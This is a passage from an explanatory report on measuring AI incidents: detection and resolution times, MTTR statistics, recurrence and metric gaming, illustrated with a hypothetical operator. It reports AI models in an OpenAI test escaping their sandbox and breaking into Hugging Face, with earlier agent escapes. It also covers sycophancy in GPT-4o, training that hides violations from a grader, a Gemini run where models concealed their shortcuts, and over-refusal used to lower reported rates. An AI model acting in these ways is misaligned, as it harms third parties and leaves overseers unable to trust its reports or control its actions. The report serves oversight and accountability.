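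| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for the model Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 or 10 for Haiku 3.5, 17 or 18 for Opus 3 |

The last column is an upper limit on the time to detection, since staff had to notice each bug before they could fix it. Anthropic doesn't say exactly when it noticed each one.

Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline that users described during the server bug. On that evidence, users notified Anthropic of the bug, and Anthropic did not detect it in Gaikwad's sense. The notification date is also debatable, because staff began investigating only weeks after the first complaints. An operator that used the date of the first complaint would report a far shorter delay than one that used the date when someone first acted on the complaints.

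The start of the incident is also debatable. The bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change. An operator that dated the incident from that jump could claim to have noticed within days. Under the draft, the incident starts at the first departure, on 5 August.

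The low early rate explains only part of the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hid the damage from Anthropic's tests. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and it has added checks for unexpected characters before it deploys changes.

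The other two bugs began while complaints about the server bug were already building up. Without the server bug, the investigation that uncovered them might have started later or not at all. Their shorter detection delays are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's monitoring could have found them quickly on its own.

Anthropic's official dates for the third bug differ slightly. Its status page lists the bug as lasting from 26 August to 5 September for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, while the postmortem dates the Haiku 3.5 rollback to 4 September. Time zones might explain the difference, as the status page uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A one-day discrepancy would matter much more for a two-day fault than for this one, which lasted ten days.

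### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately run the test without the safeguards it uses in released products. Because the incident arose in testing, a log of production traffic would not include it, even though it harmed another company.

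The main dates come from the two companies' own accounts:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to unexpected activity in the same type of test, and they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes an affected internal system offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 9–13 July | The models carry out the activity that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
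| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to unexpected behaviour by its models |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face recovered records of activity from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, including roughly two and a half days inside its own systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the start to 8 July, which was still the date in California when the first recovered action occurred.

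Time to detection is measured between different events for each company. For Hugging Face, it starts when the models entered its systems, around 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on Saturday 11 July. Its time to detection was therefore between a few hours and two and a half days.

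Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. In Gaikwad's terms, this shortens the step from detection to notification.

OpenAI's clock should start when its models first departed from what it intended, but that date depends on what belongs to the incident:

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June, an earlier breach of OpenAI's own systems | 27 June, first alert | 1 day |
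| 11 July, compromise of Hugging Face begins | 19 July, alert | 8 days |
| 9 July, first activity that Hugging Face recovered | 19 July, alert | 10 days |
| 9 July, first activity that Hugging Face recovered | 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 11 days |

The one-day figure looks best, but it describes the most serious missed opportunity. If the June breach and the July intrusion are one incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm almost two weeks before the models reached Hugging Face, and staff investigated but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a team inside OpenAI had seen models go online without permission about a month before that alert. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

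If the July intrusion is a separate incident, eight to ten days is a fairer figure, though even this may make the monitoring look more effective than it was. The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems that day and initially showed no connection with Hugging Face. Staff found the connection by investigating the alert and comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. By then OpenAI had read about the intrusion in Hugging Face's public disclosure and asked about its own data.

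### Dwell time in computer security

Security teams use "dwell time" to mean how long an intruder is in a network before anyone discovers them. Their years of data on it show that the average can depend strongly on who discovers the intruder.

In the cases that Mandiant investigated, the median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, even though the share of intrusions that organisations first discovered themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the time for those internal discoveries at about nine days in 2025, down from ten in 2024.

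Mandiant attributes the rise largely to a change in the kinds of intruder. Spies try to stay hidden, as do North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities, and the median dwell time in both types of case was 122 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also mentions that attackers are getting better at evading defences. Both explanations could be right, and the overall median doesn't show how much each contributed.

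Some attackers shorten the dwell time by announcing themselves. A ransomware gang locks a company's files and demands money to unlock them, so it has to tell the victim. Attackers were the first to inform the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, and in 14% of all cases. Google Cloud published the median dwell time for each source of discovery in 2024:

| Who revealed the intrusion | Median dwell time in 2024 |
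|---|---|
| The attacker | 5 days |
| The organisation itself | 10 days |
| Another outside party | 26 days |

A year with more ransomware would probably have a shorter median dwell time, even if no company had improved its monitoring.

Some faults in AI services are easier to notice than others. Thai characters in the middle of an English reply are obvious, and Anthropic rolled back the bug that caused them after 8 days. A server bug that only made replies worse lasted 30 days before the first fix. Flattery, which users seldom report, can last even longer.

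Suppose Fernhill has 20 incidents in a year. Its monitoring detects 10 of them after 10 days each, and users report the other 10, which are conspicuous, after 1 day each, so the mean delay is 5.5 days. The next year, monitoring detects 5 incidents after 10 days each, and users report 15 after 1 day each. The mean falls to 3.25 days, although neither source has become faster. Gaikwad's draft requires operators to state how they learned of each incident, so readers could compare the delays by source and see that they were still 10 days for monitoring and 1 day for user reports.

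## Time to resolution

The fault was already a week old when a Fernhill reviewer read the flag on the epilepsy reply at 09:00 on Monday 9 March. Time to resolution starts when the reviewer reads the flag, but operators disagree about when it ends. Gaikwad lists three intervals that operators have called MTTR, which are the first three rows of this table. The fourth row is measured from when the fault began.

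| Interval called MTTR | Fernhill's dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notification to mitigation | 9 March, 09:00 to 10 March, 16:00 | 31 hours |
| Notification to recovery | 9 March, 09:00 to 11 March, 12:00 | 51 hours |
| Recovery to reversion | 11 March to 2 April | About 22 days |
| Start of the fault to mitigation | 2 March, 10:00 to 10 March, 16:00 | 198 hours |

The last row follows GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a handbook page from a company that runs a platform for software developers. GitLab's MTTR is also a median, although the M normally stands for mean. If nobody recorded when customers first felt the impact, GitLab measures from the time somebody declared the incident. Fernhill's staff confirmed their incident at 11:00 on 10 March, so measuring from then would cut Fernhill's figure from 198 hours to 5.

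### What a fix leaves in place

Gaikwad's draft avoids the word "repair" because a misbehaving model has no part that engineers can replace to fix the problem, as they can with a broken disk. Operators can change what users see in several ways, but most of these do not remove the cause.

| Fix | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The standing instructions the model reads before each conversation | The trained tendency, which may resurface when the instructions don't quite fit |
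| Tighter filter | Which replies reach users | The model still writes the bad replies |
| Rollback | Users get the previous model | The training method that produced the fault, which could produce it again |
| Retraining | The model itself | Possibly new faults |

Microsoft's security team responds to AI incidents in stages. Responders aim to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend the blocks to thousands of related items. Changes to classifiers or the model come later. The team considers block lists necessary at first but unworkable as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt to them.

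A filter can nevertheless stay in place for months. Suppose Fernhill's model produces 100 replies a day that praise people for stopping their medicine, and a new filter catches 95 of them. Users now see five a day, complaints stop, and the engineers move on to something more urgent. The incident looks almost over when measured after the filter, but the model still produces 100 of these replies a day, and all of them will reach users on any day the filter is down. The filter may also block sound advice to a patient whose doctor did tell her to stop.

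Gaikwad's draft calls this state recovered but not reverted, and notes it is often the longest part of an incident. If the operator decides to keep the filter for good, it must record reversion as "not applicable" and say that the temporary fix became permanent. An entry of zero days would suggest the operator had removed the fix at once.

Recovery also takes time to verify, because one good reply to a prompt that previously failed is weak evidence of a fix. Suppose the fault produced 5 bad replies per million. By the rule of three, Fernhill would have to grade 600,000 replies after the fix and find no bad ones to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, which would take six days at 100,000 replies a day. If it finds none, Fernhill can then date the recovery to the moment of the fix, but a recovery time published on the first afternoon would be a guess.

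### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's account of its over-flattering GPT-4o update gives enough dates to time most of the response:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The update starts to reach users |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as expected, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins |
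| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes, after about 24 hours |

OpenAI took less than a day to mitigate the fault and about two days to recover, measured from Sunday's conclusion. Recovery took about five days measured from when the first users were affected. The end of the rollback also depends on which users are counted. According to The Decoder (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 April that free users had the old model back overnight and that paying users would follow later that day.

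The starting point for these intervals is also debatable. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests and a small trial with users looked good. Response time can't be measured from before the bad behaviour reaches users, so none of these intervals include the earliest warning.

OpenAI's two posts about the GPT‑4o rollback don't say when a corrected update replaced the old model. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI was still testing fixes. The second, a fuller account on 2 May, gave an "early assessment" that several changes to training had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. One of these changes was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

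Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery. If the prompt contributed to the flattery, Sunday's change removed part of the cause as well as reducing the harm.

### Grok's partial fixes

No single fix marks the end of the incident involving Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, but people could still use the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing,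 including for paying subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still obtained sexualised images.

An operator could date the mitigation to 9 January, about two weeks after the start, because the restriction reduced the number of people who could make such images. The change on 14 January covered one route to the model, but later tests suggest that the behaviour continued through others. On that evidence, recovery was still incomplete at the end of January, and an operator that measured time to recovery up to its own announcement would understate it.

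### Automatic and human responses

When an automatic filter reduces the harm before any employee knows of the fault, the time from notification to mitigation is negative. Gaikwad's draft requires operators to measure these cases from detection and to keep them separate from cases where a person acted. People need a minimum time to approve, deploy and check a fix, however quickly the alarm went off. Cases where a system prepares a fix and waits for someone to authorise it belong in a separate group, because their resolution time includes that person's delay.

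Averaging incidents mitigated by software with those mitigated by staff can hide a slower human response. Suppose Fernhill has ten incidents in a year. Software mitigates two within a minute each, and staff take 10 hours over each of the other eight, so the mean is about 8 hours. The next year, also with ten incidents, software mitigates eight just as quickly and staff take 20 hours over each of the other two. The mean falls to about 4 hours, although staff take twice as long per incident. Staff may be slower because they now handle only the hardest cases, but the combined mean doesn't show that either.

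Operators sometimes publish how quickly they could respond rather than how quickly they did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This figure excludes the time before someone gives the order. On 27 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue, so a faster halt would have changed nothing that day.

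After the intrusion, OpenAI also promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem stays unresolved. The automatic pause addresses the delay in June more directly, because it doesn't depend on somebody choosing to stop. Both promises describe a design, and an operator could support them by publishing the times it measured in drills and real incidents. Stopping output is easier than restoring good output. For example, OpenAI spread the GPT-4o rollback over about 24 hours to keep ChatGPT stable and avoid introducing new faults.

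### Means, medians and percentiles

Suppose nine incidents at Fernhill last 1 hour each and a tenth lasts 191 hours. The mean is 20 hours, although no incident lasted close to that long. The median is 1 hour, and it would still be 1 hour if the longest incident had lasted a year. Gaikwad recommends publishing the median with a high percentile, and requires reporting the number of incidents used to calculate them.

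A 90th percentile time to resolution requires at least 10 incidents, because a tenth of them should fall above that value, and a 95th percentile requires at least 20. Under the draft, operators with fewer incidents should report the longest one as the maximum. Fernhill has about 20 incidents a year, or five a quarter, so it can't report either percentile quarterly.

Ten incidents is a bare minimum for reporting a 90th percentile. Software packages use different rules to calculate percentiles in small samples, and for the ten incidents above, three common rules give 1, 20 and 172 hours. Fernhill would do better to list all ten durations, which takes one line.

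GitLab uses two simpler figures alongside its median: the share of its most serious incidents that staff mitigate within 30 minutes, and the number of incidents that take more than an hour. Fernhill's long incident would at least show up in that second figure, but a 61-minute incident would count the same as a 191-hour one.

Users see more of the long incidents than any of these figures suggest. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains this with the inspection paradox: a user who turns up at a random moment during an incident has probably landed in a long one, because long incidents fill more of the time. The average remaining wait is:

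average wait = mean of the squared durations ÷ (2 × mean duration)

For Fernhill's ten incidents, the average remaining wait is 3,649 ÷ 40, or about 91 hours. The longest incident accounts for 191 of the 200 hours, so nearly every affected user encounters that one. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives an example in which the median outage lasts 30 minutes and one in 100 lasts over 10 hours. The MTTR is just over an hour, but Brooker puts the customers' average at around six. By the formula, six hours is the average full length of the outage a customer encounters, and the average remaining wait is about three hours.

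### Incidents that are still open

Some incidents are still open when a quarter ends. Statisticians call their durations censored. Fernhill knows that an incident has lasted at least 20 days, but not how long it will last in total. GitLab's reported metrics include only incidents with a resolution time, so they omit open incidents, however long those have lasted.

Suppose Fernhill has resolved six incidents, after 1, 2, 2, 4, 7 and 10 days, and four others have been open for 3, 8, 20 and 30 days. The Kaplan–Meier method, which its two authors published in 1958 for problems such as patient survival, uses each open incident for as long as Fernhill has observed it. On every day that an incident ends, the method multiplies the share still open by:

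1 − (incidents resolved that day ÷ incidents still under observation)

| Day | Under observation | Resolved | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 31% |

Only six incidents are under observation on day 4 because Fernhill has tracked one of the open incidents for just three days. The share still open first falls below half on day 7, so the estimated median is 7 days. Leaving out the open incidents would give a median of 3 days, and treating them all as resolved on the last day of the quarter would give 5.5 days.

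The method can't give a mean time to resolution here because the longest incidents are still open. It also assumes that an open incident is as likely to be resolved soon as any other that has lasted as long. If Fernhill's engineers have given up on the two oldest open incidents, that assumption is false and the estimate is too optimistic.

### Can MTTR reveal an improvement?

Boards usually want to know whether the response is getting faster. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič tested whether MTTR can show this. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Davidovič used data from three unnamed companies, which had 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents according to Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022).

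The simulation repeatedly split a company's incidents at random into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the groups' mean time to resolution (MTTR). Because the improvement was real, a useful metric should have shown it nearly every time. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022), a conference talk on the results, reports that the improved group's MTTR was longer about a third of the time. In other runs, it was shorter by far more than 10%.

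*Measuring Incident Duration* (Benninghoff, 2025) summarises Davidovič's other findings. MTTR could appear to improve when nothing had changed, and medians and 95th percentiles worked no better. The geometric mean worked, but only with 500 or more incidents. It averages the logarithms of the durations and converts the result back, which reduces the influence of very long incidents. The geometric mean of Fernhill's ten incident durations is 1.7 hours.

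Benninghoff then used a simulation to estimate how many incidents an operator would need to detect a statistically significant fall in the geometric mean duration. The simulated incidents had a median duration of about 70 minutes, and 5% lasted more than nine hours.

| True reduction in duration | Incidents before and after | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 each | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 each | 47% |
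| 10% | 4,000 each | 96% |
| 25% | 100 each | 38% |
| 50% | 100 each | 97% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years of data to detect a 10% improvement reliably, but only two years to detect a halving. Fernhill, with 20 a year, would detect a halving about 40% of the time under the same assumptions.

Researchers at the software company Verica went further and argued that companies should stop using MTTR. They run the VOID, a database of public reports on software failures, and repeated Davidovič's test on about 7,000 incidents. The trade publication CSO quotes their 2022 report as finding that a 10% cut in durations didn't reliably lower MTTR at any sample size. That claim is probably too strong. In a later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, the VOID's founder, Nash, describes one company with thousands of incidents whose results came close to the true 10%, though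 they were still sometimes wrong. Benninghoff's result also depends on durations following a lognormal distribution, which forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the VOID's data didn't fit that distribution at every company. This disagreement hardly matters for an operator of Fernhill's size.

MTTR also rises when an organization prevents short incidents, and more data wouldn't fix this weakness. If Fernhill had prevented its nine one-hour incidents, its mean would have risen from 20 hours to 191, despite fewer incidents and less total incident time.

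### Duration and harm

According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, companies resolved 53% of the incidents in the VOID's 2021 report within two hours. This is the time visible to outsiders, and staff may have kept working afterwards. By late 2022, Verica had collected nearly 10,000 incidents and found no correlation between how long they lasted and how severe they were. One company's quarterly figures looked terrible because of a 116-hour incident that consisted of updating some logs. Companies assign the severity levels themselves, often on public status pages, so inconsistent labels may have hidden a weak correlation.

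A chatbot fault produces bad replies for as long as it lasts, so duration affects harm, but the share of replies affected can matter more. At Fernhill, a fault in one reply per million would produce about 1,000 bad replies in a month, while a fault in one reply per hundred would produce nearly 14,000 in an hour. Alongside each duration, Fernhill could publish the number of bad replies that reached users before mitigation, using the same estimates as for its violation rate.

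### Failures in AI inference services

Figures on how long AI services take to fix faults are scarce. The most detailed are in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), which covers 156 high-severity incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. The 75th percentile of time to mitigation, measured from the start of the fault, was about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May.

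Most of these 156 incidents were reliability failures. About 60% arose in the software that runs the models, often because requests timed out, and another 20% in the underlying infrastructure. Only about five involved invalid output. The study lists an error code for every incident, so none would meet Gaikwad's definition of an output behavior incident, which requires that the service return no error. Harmful replies could easily take longer to fix, because staff must first agree that something is wrong.

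The breakdown of responses shows how much of the work people still did:

| First effective action | Share of incidents | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | Staff decided to wait |
| Urgent change to code or configuration | 28% | Staff |
| Extra computing capacity | 10% | Staff |
| Restart | 9% | Partly automatic |
| Sending traffic elsewhere | 4% | Partly automatic |
| Deleting a deployment | 1% | Staff |

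Automatic monitoring caught 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, so detection was much more automated than mitigation. In nearly half the incidents, staff only watched, typically because the fault was temporary or the system recovered on its own. The duration of those incidents reflects the fault more than the response, so an operator that wants to judge its staff should report them separately.

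Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the rise from April to May to the time manual fixes take, especially urgent code changes, which need checking before release. The rise could also be due to chance. If each month had about 50 incidents, with durations as spread out as in Benninghoff's simulation, a gap that large would arise about one time in five without any real change. Ranganathan and colleagues also left out higher percentiles because they considered extreme cases less useful in daily work. Brooker objects to leaving out such cases because the longest incidents dominate what customers experience.

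### Recurrence as a check on closure

A fast resolution is of little use if the fault comes back. Gaikwad's recurrence rate is the share of incidents in a period that belong to a class the operator had already closed. If 5 of Fernhill's 20 incidents in a year are repeats, the rate is 25%. The rate may fall because fixes are lasting or because the operator is missing more repeats, so the draft requires an estimate of detection coverage alongside it.

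Fernhill could check its closures directly by counting how many closed incidents return within 90 days. If it closes 16 in a quarter and 4 return, 25% of its fixes failed. It has to wait 90 days after the last closure before publishing that share, or use Kaplan–Meier again, with the return of the fault as the event.

When a problem returns because staff removed a temporary fix too soon, it is a continuation and lengthens the original recovery time instead. Suppose Fernhill records recovery after 2 days, removes a filter 14 days later, and needs another day to restore good behaviour. The time to recovery is then 17 days, and Fernhill must correct the 2-day figure if it has already published it.

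OpenAI's fixes for incidents in its own research systems didn't last. In May 2026, AI agents used a flaw in an internal service for software packages to reach the internet, and a team withdrew their access that month. In late June, agents found another flaw and took control of the service. The activity behind the Hugging Face intrusion began within days of OpenAI's response. Two of the three incidents count as recurrences if the class is "agents escape their test environment" and OpenAI had closed each case, but none do if each technical flaw is its own class.

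## How the metrics are gamed

Many of the distortions described so far arise by accident, for example when a grader's standards drift. Gaming means deliberately improving a reported number without making users safer. Suppose Fernhill's directors promise the safety team a bonus if the violation rate falls from 20 to 15 per million. The team could earn the bonus by fixing the model or by changing what it counts, and the second is usually quicker.

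Some gaming is deliberate, such as a manager telling reviewers to record a hospital case as minor. Much of the rest comes from how reviewers settle doubtful cases under pressure. A reviewer who can't decide between severity levels 2 and 3 will tend to choose level 2 if they know that level 3 means a week of meetings with the legal team. After 50 such decisions, the figures may be about as distorted as if someone had falsified them. Employers who keep their own workplace injury records face the same temptation.

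Fernhill could distinguish drift from manipulation by slipping invented cases into the reviewers' queue, some clear-cut and some doubtful. Reviewers who are drifting should still grade a death as level 4 and make mistakes mainly on the doubtful cases, whereas manipulation is likely to affect clear cases too. A manager who orders manipulation needs disciplining. The remedy for drift is to give the grading to people whose bonus doesn't depend on it.

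### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

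measure = goal + discrepancy

Anyone who picks the option with the best score on a metric is selecting partly for good results on the underlying goal and partly for differences between the metric and the goal that make the option look better than it is.

Suppose Fernhill trains 100 candidate updates and releases the one with the lowest measured violation rate. The candidates' true rates average 20 per million with a standard deviation of 4, the measurement errors average zero with a standard deviation of 3, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the winner will have a measured rate of about 7.5 per million and a true rate of about 12. It is much safer than a typical candidate, but more than a third of its apparent improvement is measurement error.

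Now suppose that one candidate in 100 writes its bad replies in a style that the grader rarely recognises, so its true rate is 40 per million but its measured rate is 2 per million. An operator that compares five candidates has a 5% chance of including one like this, and an operator that compares 100 has a 63% chance. If one is included, the operator will almost certainly release it because no other candidate measures as low, so comparing more candidates makes users less safe in this example.

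The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. When extreme errors are common enough, the correlation can turn negative, so that further selection does harm. They suggest that in such cases, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 may be safe only for picking out roughly the top half of the options, and that safely picking out the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

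Goodhart's law therefore has exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) includes a "benign" case in which the measure becomes less informative but the goal keeps improving, as with Fernhill's bell-curve errors. It also suggests combining several measures of the same goal, which might be harder to over-optimise than a single measure. Both papers use assumed distributions, and nobody has published the distribution of errors in a real operator's incident figures.

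The equation also covers unintended errors. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that puts deliberate exploitation of a measure in a separate "adversarial" category. Another category, "causal", covers acting on something that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Fernhill would make that mistake if it hid the complaint button and treated the drop in complaints as an improvement.

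### Lowering the violation rate

Fernhill's model also writes a title and four suggested follow-up questions for each of its 200 million monthly conversations. Counting these as outputs would add 1 billion items that rarely break policy, and the rate would fall from 20 to 10 per million. Counting agent steps can have the same effect, since most steps, such as opening a file, can do little harm. Growth in a low-risk product also lowers the rate, but this isn't gaming if the operator discloses the change in product mix.

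A company can also lower its incident rate by narrowing its policy so that fewer outputs count as violations. Suppose 4,000 of the month's 20,000 violating outputs are bad medical advice. If Fernhill rewrites its rule to forbid only advice that is likely to kill someone, 3,000 of them no longer count as violations and the rate drops from 20 to 17 per million. Some rules should be narrowed, so a policy change isn't proof of gaming.

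A team can also lower its measured violation rate by sampling less where violations are likely. Risky requests make up 0.1% of Fernhill's traffic and produce 15 of the 20 violations per million. If Fernhill samples them half as often as other requests and doesn't correct for this, its estimate falls to 12.5 per million. The bias may be hard to spot in the sampling rules, because a team might have a defensible technical reason to grade only English conversations or to skip those too long for the grader.

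If Fernhill made all three changes, and the newly permitted medical replies all came from ordinary requests, it would report a rate of just under 5 per million. Its directors would see the rate fall by three quarters even though the model had written exactly the same replies.

The most direct method is to make the model refuse more often. Fernhill gets 1 million risky requests a month, and 15,000 of them receive a violating reply. If the model refused 80% of risky requests at random, violations from those requests would drop to 3,000 and the overall rate to 8 per million. But the model would also refuse 788,000 requests that it would have answered acceptably, about 66 for every violation it avoided. Some of those would come from people with suicidal thoughts, for whom a bare refusal could be dangerous. Avoiding 12,000 violating replies is a real gain, so this is a borderline case of gaming.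 It becomes misleading when Fernhill publishes the lower rate without reporting the added refusals.

### Fewer and milder incidents

Fernhill has about 20 incidents a year, and its rules merge cases that share a cause. Staff who interpret "cause" broadly could put six unrelated medical faults into one record called "health advice", treat other subjects the same way and report only five incidents for the year. Merging also hides recurrences, because a fault that returns while its record is open doesn't count as a new incident.

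Severity ratings can be gamed in a similar way wherever a level triggers extra scrutiny. At Fernhill, a loss over $50,000 is level 3, so a reviewer might value a lost customer list at $49,000 to keep the incident at level 2. Suppose Fernhill had 12 level 2 incidents and 6 level 3 incidents in the two years before the bonus, then 17 and 1 in the two years after. Level 3 incidents fell by 83%, while the total stayed at 18. If a third of such incidents still belonged at level 3, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing so few at that level. Better emergency work could also have kept losses down, so the pattern justifies an investigation but doesn't prove gaming.

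Health researchers have developed more sensitive tests for this kind of bunching. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* examined data from four sites between 2007 and 2012, a period during which New Zealand introduced a six-hour target for emergency department stays. One test looked at all recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes. About 10% of those times should end in 0, like any other digit. If far more do, staff have probably been recording exactly 360 minutes for patients who stayed slightly longer. The researchers also looked for spikes in the number of recorded stays close to the limit. Fernhill could run a similar check on losses recorded just under $50,000, but it would need many more incidents than it has.

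### Shorter response times

Starting the clock at confirmation instead of notification cuts the reported response time for the epilepsy incident from 31 hours to 5. It also rewards delay, because staff who confirm an incident only once the fix is ready can report a time close to zero.

Staff can move the end of the interval just as easily. Suppose they block a fault with a filter after 10 hours. They remove the filter six days later, the fault returns, and they block it again after 8 hours. Six days later they remove the filter again, the fault returns, and they find a lasting fix in 6 hours. The fault has gone unresolved for 13 days. If staff close the record at each mitigation and reopen the case under a new number, Fernhill can report three incidents with an average resolution time of 8 hours. Splitting the case adds two incidents to the count, so it helps a team that is under pressure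 to resolve incidents quickly. Merging is more useful to a team that needs to report fewer incidents.

### Traces and countermeasures

Each method improves one figure and usually disturbs another:

| Method | Trace | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Counting trivial outputs or agent steps | Outputs per conversation jump from 5 to 10, while affected users stay at 300 per million | Publish the rate per user, and recalculate old quarters when the definition of an output changes |
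| Narrowing the policy | One category drops on the day the policy changes, but complaints about it don't | Grade the same sample under the old and new policies, and publish both rates |
| Sampling less where trouble is likely | Some topics, languages or hours have a smaller share of the sample than of the traffic | Have a program pick outputs at random, and weight each group by its share of traffic |
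| Refusing more | Refusals of harmless requests rise, and more users rephrase their question or leave | Publish the rate of needless refusals beside the violation rate |
| Merging cases | Records stay open longer and contain more bad replies each | Ask an outsider to regroup a sample of cases under the written rules |
| Downgrading severity | Cases pile up just below the line, and most revised grades go down | Keep every grade with its date, and have people with no stake in the result regrade a sample |
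| Starting the clock at confirmation | The gap between notification and confirmation grows | Log the notification time automatically and start there |
| Closing at mitigation and reopening | New records resemble ones that staff closed days earlier | Link the records and measure the whole period |

An operator could also hide an awkward case by never confirming it. Gaikwad's draft defines a measure that would help detect this, the share of reported occurrences that staff confirm as incidents. If Fernhill usually confirms 20 of every 50 but confirms only 10 of 50 in one quarter, someone should read the other 40. More false alarms would also lower the share, so a drop is a reason for an auditor to investigate, not proof that cases were hidden. The draft also requires each report to state which event coincided with closure, which would expose an operator that closes its records at mitigation.

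Publishing more figures can help attackers. Gaikwad warns that an estimate of detection coverage shows outsiders how much the operator misses, and that the share of confirmed cases indicates how much noise an attacker would need to create to keep staff busy. Fernhill could show the most sensitive figures to an auditor and publish the rest.

### Models trained against the measure

The methods so far require a person to change a definition, a sample or a record, but training an AI model can change a metric without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, an operator scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If Fernhill uses the same grader to score replies in training and to measure its violation rate, the measured rate may fall because training removed violations or because it replaced them with violations the grader can't detect.

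Suppose the grader catches 18 of the 20 violations per million before training, and reviewers have already removed the false alarms. Training then cuts the violations the grader catches by 90%. The table shows two possible outcomes for the rest.

| Violations per million | Caught | Missed | True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| After training, if the rest are gone | 1.8 | 2 | 3.8 | 2 |
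| After training, if half of the rest are now in a form the grader misses | 1.8 | 10.1 | 11.9 | 2 |

Fernhill reports 2 per million in both cases because it divides the 1.8 by the 90% recall it measured before training. In the last row, recall has fallen to 15%. The traces listed above would be missing, since staff haven't changed the policy, the sample or the denominator.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar result that Google produced by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

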